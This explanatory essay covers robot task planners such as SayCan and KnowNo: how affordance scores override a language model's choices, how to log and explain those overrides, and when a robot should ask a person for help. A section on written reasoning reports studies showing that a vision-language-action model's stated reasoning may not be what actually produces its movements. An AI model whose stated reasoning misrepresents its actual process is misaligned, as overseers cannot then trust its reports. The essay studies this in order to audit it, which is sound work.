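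The heatmap still helps during training, because learning to predict it shapes features that the action part does use. In RoboCasa's simulated kitchen tasks, adding videos of people lowered success from 57.3% to 55.1% without the affordance predictions, but raised it from 63.7% to 69.4% with them. On a running robot, however, the heatmap is a by-product that the action part doesn't use. The heatmap will usually agree with the map, but an auditor who wants to explain a movement should display the map.

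*AffordanceVLA* (Yu, You and colleagues, 2026) takes the more direct route of predicting which object to act on, where to touch it and its 3D shape, then passing all three to the part of the model that generates actions. Information flows only in that direction, so the movement can't alter the prediction. Yu, You and colleagues report gains of 1.5% on LIBERO and 38.2% on a version of LIBERO with changes to the lighting, layout and camera, both measured against π0, the model they built on. These gains are good evidence for the whole design, but they don't isolate how the predicted region affects any one movement.

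Yu and colleagues also describe a different approach in the latest general-purpose models, π0.5 and π0.7, which learn to predict intermediate items such as bounding boxes during training but don't produce them when the robot is working. If so, such a model may have learned a good deal about where objects can be gripped without outputting any explicit affordances while the robot works.

### Whether the written reasoning moves the robot

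Models that write out their reasoning before acting are easier to follow, and readers may assume the robot is doing what the text describes. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (2026) distinguishes functional reasoning, which improves performance, from faithful reasoning, which reflects the process that actually produces the action. According to the paper, developers have mostly trained for functional reasoning. A model could succeed more often because it learned to write about grasp points, and still compute its grasps from something else.

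The 2026 paper *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions* tests the connection by changing the text. Swapping one object name for another in the instruction made a model called DeepThinkVLA fail more often on a set of LIBERO tasks. The paper then keeps the faulty instruction but replaces the model's reasoning with the text it had written for the correct instruction. This recovered 47.8 percentage points of the lost success, so the robot largely followed the correct reasoning over the wrong instruction.

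The text can control the movement, but how much it does depends on the task. Across forty tasks in four LIBERO suites, most of the damage from corrupting the reasoning came in tasks where only the language determined the goal. If a scene allows only one sensible action, the model may choose it from the image even if the text is wrong. A builder who wants people to correct a robot by editing its reasoning should test this in scenes with several plausible goals, where an edit could change what the robot does.

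The experiment also doesn't rule out influences that are absent from the text. Suppose the reasoning text is "pick up the sponge", and changing it to "pick up the can" sends the arm to the can. The text then controls which object the robot picks up. But it may not affect whether the robot grips the sponge from above or from the side, and if a verifier makes that choice later, the verifier won't appear in the text.

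*Do What You Say* (2025) proposes checking, while the robot runs, whether the physical outcome of a model's movements matches its written plan. This check is a critic because it can change which movement the robot makes. The log should therefore include the check and the candidate movements it rejected. Because the check measures agreement with the plan, a movement that faithfully carries out a bad plan will pass.

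## Showing an override to the person who reads the plan

SayCan's developers call the system interpretable. Ahn and colleagues describe its plans as "fully explainable". Ichter and Hausman write that a user can easily understand a decision by looking at the separate language and affordance scores, and they expect this to make the robot safer to work with. But a printed plan leaves those scores out, and even a reader who has them may not learn why a skill scored low.

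### What the coloured bars show

The three bars for each skill on the SayCan website let a reader spot an override without doing any arithmetic. In the sponge example, "pick up the sponge" has the longest blue bar (language), but its red bar (affordance) is short, so "find a sponge" has the longest green bar (combined).

The bars also have an advantage over a written explanation, because they show the numbers the planner used. A language model could write a plausible explanation afterwards that has nothing to do with the choice. Ahn and colleagues similarly consider their free-generation baseline less interpretable because it produces no probabilities for the alternatives.

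However, a short red bar shows that a skill scored low but not why. The sponge may be out of reach, the robot may already be holding it, or the value function may have misjudged the image. The bar for "done" is short because its score is a constant set by hand. The bars show which score decided the step, but a reader also needs the reason for that score to judge whether the decision was sensible.

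Normalising the scores also hides how much probability the language model gave to the listed skills in total. Ahn and colleagues chart normalised language and affordance scores, which keep the ratios between skills but not the original levels. Suppose one user asks for an apple, and the two best skill labels have language scores of 0.40 and 0.10. Another user asks for music, and the two best labels have 0.0004 and 0.0001. If every other label scores zero, dividing by the total gives 0.8 and 0.2 in both cases. The blue bars for the language scores look the same, although for the music request the model gave 99.95% of its probability to text that isn't on the skill list.

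Normalising can also hide how low the affordance scores are if all of them come from a learned critic. Scores of 0.04 and 0.01 produce the same normalised bars as 0.8 and 0.2. On the kitchen robot, the constant score for putting things down prevents this.

Google Research's demo makes low scores even harder to notice, because a reader could easily mistake the winner's rescaled 1.00 for certainty.

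A builder can fix much of this by printing the raw scores next to the bars. The display should always include the skill that the language model scored highest, because a list of the top five combined scores can omit that skill if the critic gave it a very low score. A low total for the raw language scores is a reason to check whether any listed skill suits the request, though awkwardly worded skill labels can also lower the total.

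Ahn and colleagues don't report a test of whether the bars helped anyone understand a decision. The claim that users can easily do so is plausible for the sponge example, but less plausible for someone in a kitchen who sees four lines of text and has never heard of a value function.

### A log entry for one override

The planner already has all the numbers it needs when it selects a skill, so a useful log entry costs almost nothing to save. Here is one for an invented step, using the kitchen robot's published rules:

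| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Request and step | "Bring me an apple", step 1 |
| Language model's favourite | "pick up the apple" |
| Executed skill | "find an apple" |
| Scores for the favourite | Language 0.55, affordance 0.20, combined 0.110 |
| Scores for the executed skill | Language 0.30, affordance 0.92, combined 0.276 |
| Source of the favourite's affordance score | Value function, raw value 0.26; completed-skill rule inactive |
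| Source of the executed skill's affordance score | Distance rule, 8 metres to the stored location |
| Margin | Executed skill ahead by a factor of 2.5 |
| Tie point | Picking affordance of 0.50, or a raw value of 0.35 |
| Runner-up | "pick up the apple" |
| Total of all raw language scores | 0.91 |
| Saved for replay | Camera image, prompt, versions of the models and policies |

The margin comes from the ratio test. Finding has 4.6 times the affordance score of picking, and picking has 1.8 times the language score of finding, so finding wins by a factor of 4.6 divided by 1.8, or about 2.5. The entry also names the runner-up because the runner-up isn't always the language model's favourite. If a third skill had a combined score of 0.270, the decision would have been very close, even though the favourite lost by a wide margin.

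A one-sentence explanation for the user could be:

> The robot went to find an apple first because its picking network gave a low score to picking one up right away, which outweighed the language model's higher score for that step.

It is reasonable to name the picking network as the cause, because raising its score to 1 would have reversed the decision and raising the distance score to 1 would not have.

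The log doesn't support the shorter, friendlier message "The robot couldn't see an apple". The apple might have been in plain view with its stem at an angle that the network handled badly. "There was a 20% chance of success" would also overstate the evidence unless somebody had checked the critic's calibration.

Other kinds of override need different sentences:

| What decided the step | Supported by the log | Goes too far |
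|---|---|---|
| A picking score of zero | "The picking score was zero, so the planner couldn't choose that skill." | "There is no sponge." |
| The constant for "done" | "Without the fixed reduction for stopping, the robot would have stopped here." | "The robot remembered that you wanted two sodas." |
| The completed-skill rule | "The planner counted the pick as complete." | "The robot is holding the sponge." |
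| An object detector | "The detector didn't find a red block." | "There is no red block on the table." |

A short program can fill in such sentences from the log without a language model. The wording will be repetitive, but each sentence will correspond to a specific number or rule.

The printed plan itself needs only a few extra words:

> 1. find an apple (language model's first choice: pick up the apple)

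This doesn't explain the override, but it does let the reader know that one occurred and that there is something to look up.

### Asking when the options are close

Reporting an override afterwards doesn't slow the robot down or change what it does. A later report is often enough for a developer reviewing yesterday's runs, but it is less useful to someone who wanted a coke and has just received a pepsi. If the robot asks before acting, the person can prevent the mistake but has to be available to answer.

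Ren, Dixit and colleagues designed KnowNo, the planner in *Robots That Ask For Help*, to limit such questions. Its language model writes several possible next steps, then gives each a probability in a multiple-choice question. KnowNo uses conformal prediction, a statistical method, to choose how many of the options to keep.

1. The builder collects example scenarios and marks the correct option in each. The experiments used 400.
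2. For each scenario, the builder subtracts the probability of the correct option from 1. A large result means that the model gave the right answer little probability.
3. The builder sorts these results from smallest to largest and takes the one at position $\lceil (N+1)(1-\epsilon) \rceil$, where $N$ is the number of scenarios and $\epsilon$ is the acceptable failure rate. This value is $\hat{q}$.
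4. At a new step, the planner keeps every option with a probability of at least $1-\hat{q}$.
5. If exactly one option remains, the robot carries it out. Otherwise, it asks a person.

With 400 scenarios and an acceptable failure rate of 15%, $\hat{q}$ is the 341st value. Suppose that value is 0.70, so the cut-off is 0.30. A user asks the robot to put "the bowl" in the microwave, and there are two bowls, one plastic and one metal. If the plastic bowl gets 0.50 and the metal one 0.35, both stay on the list and the robot asks which one the user meant. If they get 0.80 and 0.12, the robot takes the plastic bowl without asking.

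This works because a new scenario from the same source is equally likely to take any position among the 400 earlier ones. The chance that the correct option makes the list is therefore at least 341 in 401, or just over 85%. That figure is an average over all the example sets the builder might have collected. Ren and colleagues made the requirement slightly stricter so that they could be 99% confident the guarantee held for the particular set they had.

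In a plan with several steps, each step affects the next, so KnowNo scores each example plan by the lowest probability that the correct option received at any step. The guarantee then applies to the whole plan.

Ren and colleagues compared KnowNo with a planner that never asks for help and with a simpler method that adds the most likely options to the list until their probabilities reach a chosen total. In one test, a robot arm sorted toy food according to a person's preferences. In the other, a mobile robot worked in an office kitchen.

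| Test | Planner | Correct plans | Completed tasks | Needed help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food sorting | KnowNo | 76% | 74% | 58% of steps, 92% of trials |
| Food sorting | Simpler list | 76% | 72% | 72% of steps, 100% of trials |
| Food sorting | Never asks | 41% | 38% | 0% |
| Kitchen | KnowNo | 87% | 76% | 67% |
| Kitchen | Simpler list | 87% | 75% | 81% |
| Kitchen | Never asks | 62% | 51% | 0% |

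KnowNo's plans met their targets of 75% for food sorting and 85% for the kitchen, but the robot needed help in nearly every food-sorting trial. The tasks were deliberately ambiguous, and the robot would presumably ask less often if its instructions were clearer. With GPT-3.5, a weaker language model, KnowNo still met its planning target in the kitchen but needed help more often, 86% of the time. Preparation also takes time, since labelling 400 examples for plans with several steps took about four hours.

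The guarantee assumes that the text given to the language model covers all the relevant objects, that the person answers correctly, and that new scenarios resemble the examples. It also assumes the robot can carry out any step it selects. In the kitchen, 87% of the plans were correct, but the robot completed only 76% of the tasks.

The assumption that the robot can carry out every step matters most for overrides, because KnowNo has no affordance scores to check it. Ren and colleagues list the uncertainty of affordance predictions among the things they hope to add.

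A builder could apply the same method to SayCan's combined scores, after dividing them by their total. This would catch close decisions, such as the one between stopping and finding a second soda, but not a mistaken veto, because a vetoed skill has a combined score of zero and no cut-off above zero can keep it on the list. If the critic vetoed the correct skill in more than 15% of the example scenarios, an 85% target would lower the cut-off to zero, and the robot would have to offer the user every skill it has.

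Ren and colleagues ran into a similar problem with another baseline, in which they gave the language model the same question in 20 different prompts and counted the answers. Sometimes none of the 20 answers was correct, so the correct option got a score of zero. Past a certain point, asking people more often no longer raised the success rate.

Vetoes therefore need a separate trigger for asking the user. The robot could ask whenever the critic vetoes a skill that the language model scores at least ten times as high as the winning skill. In the earlier veto example, the language model scored picking up the sponge 98 times as high as finding it, so the robot would ask. "Is there a sponge in front of me?" would be a better question than "Which skill should I use?" because the user can answer it by looking at the counter.

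### Returning the refusal to the language model

SayCan's prompt never includes the reason for an override. A builder could add it, so that the language model can suggest something else.

In *Inner Monologue*, Huang, Xia and colleagues (2022) describe a related system that adds short reports to the language model's prompt while the robot works, such as whether the last skill succeeded and which objects are in the scene. They tested it in SayCan's kitchen over 120 runs. In some of these, people deliberately interfered to make the robot's skills fail.

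| Tasks | SayCan | With success reports | With success and object reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handling objects, undisturbed | 50.0% | 62.5% | 75.0% |
| Handling and driving, undisturbed | 50.0% | 50.0% | 75.0% |
| Drawers, undisturbed | 83.3% | 83.3% | 100.0% |
| Handling objects, disturbed | 12.5% | 25.0% | 33.3% |
| Handling and driving, disturbed | 0.0% | 25.0% | 75.0% |
| Drawers, disturbed | 0.0% | 44.4% | 44.4% |
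| All | 30.8% | 48.7% | 60.4% |

The benefit was largest when people interfered, since SayCan has no reliable way to notice that a skill has failed and try again. But these results don't show what happens when a planner returns a veto to the language model. In this kitchen, the affordance scores still overruled the model, and Huang and colleagues note that the scores "do not communicate back to the language model". The reports covered objects in the scene and the outcomes of skills the robot had tried. People supplied the object reports, so a robot using its own detector might have done worse.

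One of their tabletop examples comes closer to returning a refusal with a reason. The robot had to put any two blocks in a purple bowl and tried to pick up a purple block that was too heavy. After the hint "the purple block is too heavy", the language model proposed finding a lighter block, and the robot completed the task. If the prompt had included only the fact that the pick failed, the model could reasonably have proposed trying the same block again.

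When an affordance score overrules the language model, the planner could add a line such as "Picking up the sponge scored 0, so the robot did not try it". The language model might then suggest opening the cupboard, which a critic that only scores the listed skills would not do. The line should give the score instead of "The sponge is unreachable", for the same reason as in the explanation to the user.

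Adding a veto to the prompt can cause further errors when the critic is wrong. In SayCan, a mistaken veto directly affects one choice, although the winning label stays in the prompt. If the prompt also includes the veto, the language model may avoid the sponge for the rest of the plan. Later steps would then show no override, because the language model would already be avoiding the sponge. An auditor would have to look for the added line in the saved prompt.

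The language model may also ignore the reports it receives. Huang and colleagues found that it sometimes proposed skills for objects that weren't in the scene. When the success detector missed a success, the robot repeated a finished skill, and when it missed a failure, the model continued as though the skill had worked. A planner that returns refusals in words should therefore keep its affordance scores as a second check.

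### Readable rules for some vetoes

A planner can rule out some skills without a neural network. A robot can't put down an apple unless it is holding one, and a sensor in the gripper can usually detect whether it is. SayCan gives putting down a constant score of 1.0, but a builder could replace the constant with a precondition, which must be true before the skill can start. The log entry would then read "Ruled out: gripper empty". This is the actual reason for the veto, and the user can check it by looking at the gripper.

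In *Grounded Decoding*, Huang and colleagues suggest handwritten rules for situations that require interpretability and hard constraints, such as safety-critical ones. They offer this as advice, not a measured result. The advice makes sense for simple physical requirements and for prohibitions such as never handing a knife to a child.

Somebody has to write every rule and keep it up to date. A readable rule can also be wrong, like the one that counted putting an object into a closed drawer as possible. But a reader can find the mistake in the rule, whereas finding a mistake in a value function may take weeks of testing.

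A builder could go further and let only rules produce a score of zero, while the learned critic gives every skill at least a small positive score. Every veto would then have a reason in words. But if the minimum is too high, the robot could choose the wrong skill. In the earlier veto example, a minimum of 0.01 would give picking up the sponge a combined score of 0.0098, just ahead of finding it at 0.0095, and the robot would reach for a sponge that may not be there. With a minimum of 0.001, the robot would still choose to find the sponge first.

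This arrangement suits skills that are harmless when they fail. For a skill that could break something, a builder may prefer to keep the critic's vetoes even though nobody can fully explain them.

### Feasibility in the model's own words

A language model or vision-language model can also judge whether a skill is feasible and answer in text. "The sponge is behind the bottle" is much easier for most people to understand than a score of 0.05, and this method also covers situations for which nobody has written a rule.

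The planner in Mullen and Manocha's *LAP, Using Action Feasibility for Improved Uncertainty Alignment* (2024) gives a language model information about the scene, asks whether an action is possible and safe, and turns the answer into a score. In tests on a real robot, the robot needed human help over 33% less often than with earlier methods, at a success rate of 70%. So a text-based check can replace some of the questions a planner like KnowNo would ask. The result doesn't show whether people understood the robot better.

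In LAP, the model's answer determines the score, so the answer is part of the decision. If the model adds an explanation, it may not be the reason for the answer, just as a robot's written reasoning doesn't always determine how it moves. An auditor can test the explanation by changing the scene. If the model rejects a pick and explains that the sponge is behind the bottle, the auditor can remove the bottle and ask again. If the model still rejects the pick but gives a different explanation, the first one was probably not the real reason.

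Even a capable model may not give a readable reason. In *Affordance-Aware Interactive Decision-Making and Execution for Ambiguous Instructions* (Xu, Lan and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5 rates requests and tools on 19 aspects of affordance, producing a list of 19 numbers for each. The robot uses these ratings to retrieve similar requests and their tools from a stored collection, then compares the tools in view with the retrieved images. It goes ahead if the best similarity is above 0.85 and explores further otherwise.

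This threshold, which Xu and colleagues call an "interpretable confidence signal", is interpretable in the same limited sense as SayCan's bars. A reader can see that the robot kept exploring because the similarity was 0.70, but not why the images matched so poorly or why GPT-5 rated a tool as it did. A builder who wants reasons in words has to ask the model for them when it makes its judgement and save them with the scores.

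A text-based check could also make the robot noticeably slower if it asks a large model about every skill, because SayCan's planner scores dozens of skills at every step. Asking only about the skill the language model scores highest and the one about to replace it would take less time.

### How often people want an explanation

None of the user studies described here tested notices that tell people when SayCan has overridden the language model. The closest evidence comes from studies of robots that fail or explain their movements, and of chatbots that refuse to answer.

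*RFM-HRI* (2026) studied how people reacted when a robot failed to retrieve medical items, a task similar to SayCan's fetching. Confusion made up 30.7% of the reactions and frustration 19.1%. People also felt less in control, with an average rating of 2.61 compared with 3.61. When asked how the robot should recover, 63.9% preferred that it talk openly about the problem ("verbal transparency"). These preferences did not differ significantly between types of failure, so a builder could reasonably start with one plain style of message for all of them.

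However, an override often prevents a failure. When the robot looks for a sponge before trying to pick it up, the user has nothing to be confused or frustrated about. People who prefer open communication after a failure may not want a message about a problem the robot avoided.

*Effective Explanations for Belief-Desire-Intention Robots* (2025) examines when people want a robot's behaviour explained. (A belief-desire-intention robot makes decisions using explicit records of its beliefs, its goals and what it has committed to doing.) Its survey about household robots tested whether people want explanations more when they are surprised. Participants rated how surprising a robot's behaviour was, said whether they wanted an explanation, and rated six types of explanation.

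If that idea is right, a button marked "Why?" won't be enough to reveal overrides. A plan that begins with "find a sponge" looks ordinary, so few people would press the button, even if the critic had wrongly rejected a sponge right in front of the robot. The printed plan needs to mark overrides even when nothing in it would surprise the reader.

But people can also get too many explanations. *Navigation Explainability for Object Avoidance with LLMs for Assistive Robots* (2026) compared three ways for a robot to explain how it was avoiding objects. The 12 participants were more satisfied with moderately frequent explanations that combined information about the situation (average rating 3.74) than with very frequent updates (3.26). They also rated the moderate version higher for trust (3.81 versus 3.49), but that difference was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.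 The study is a reason to be careful about frequent notices, but it had too few participants to support choosing an exact number.

In *RFM-HRI*, repeated failures moved people from uncertainty to irritation. Repeated notices could have a similar effect if each one sounds like an admission of failure. *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (2026) raises the possibility that users may see an AI system's occasional refusal to answer as caution but frequent refusals as incompetence, so it tests whether explanations help less when refusals are common. Showing a message such as "I can't pick up the sponge" before every search would make a robot that is working normally look as if it keeps failing.

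A SayCan-style planner could produce a lot of override notices. A robot that handles 20 requests a day, with two overrides in each, would send 40 notices a day. Most would probably be about the order of steps, such as finding an object before picking it up.

The planner can log every override, put a small mark next to the affected steps, and interrupt the user only when the result may change. One simple test is to check whether the rejected skill appears later in the plan. If the robot rejects "pick up the sponge" at step 1 and executes it at step 2, the override only delayed it. The user should probably be told if the robot rejects "find a coke" and never returns to it. Since SayCan plans one step at a time, this test works only at the end of a plan. A notice before the robot acts has to use information available earlier, such as whether the override changed the object or rejected a skill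 that the language model had scored far above the others. Overrides of "done" need their own rule, because "done" ends every finished plan and the test would always count them as delays.

Builders should also test whether notices help people find mistakes, not only whether people like them, because a friendly explanation could increase trust in a bad override. Participants could read plans in which half of the critic's overrides were wrong. Some would see only the printed plan, some the plan with a mark and a one-sentence explanation, and some the full scores. All would see the same photograph of the scene and decide which overrides to reverse. The best display would be the one that led people to reverse the largest number of wrong overrides while leaving the right ones alone.
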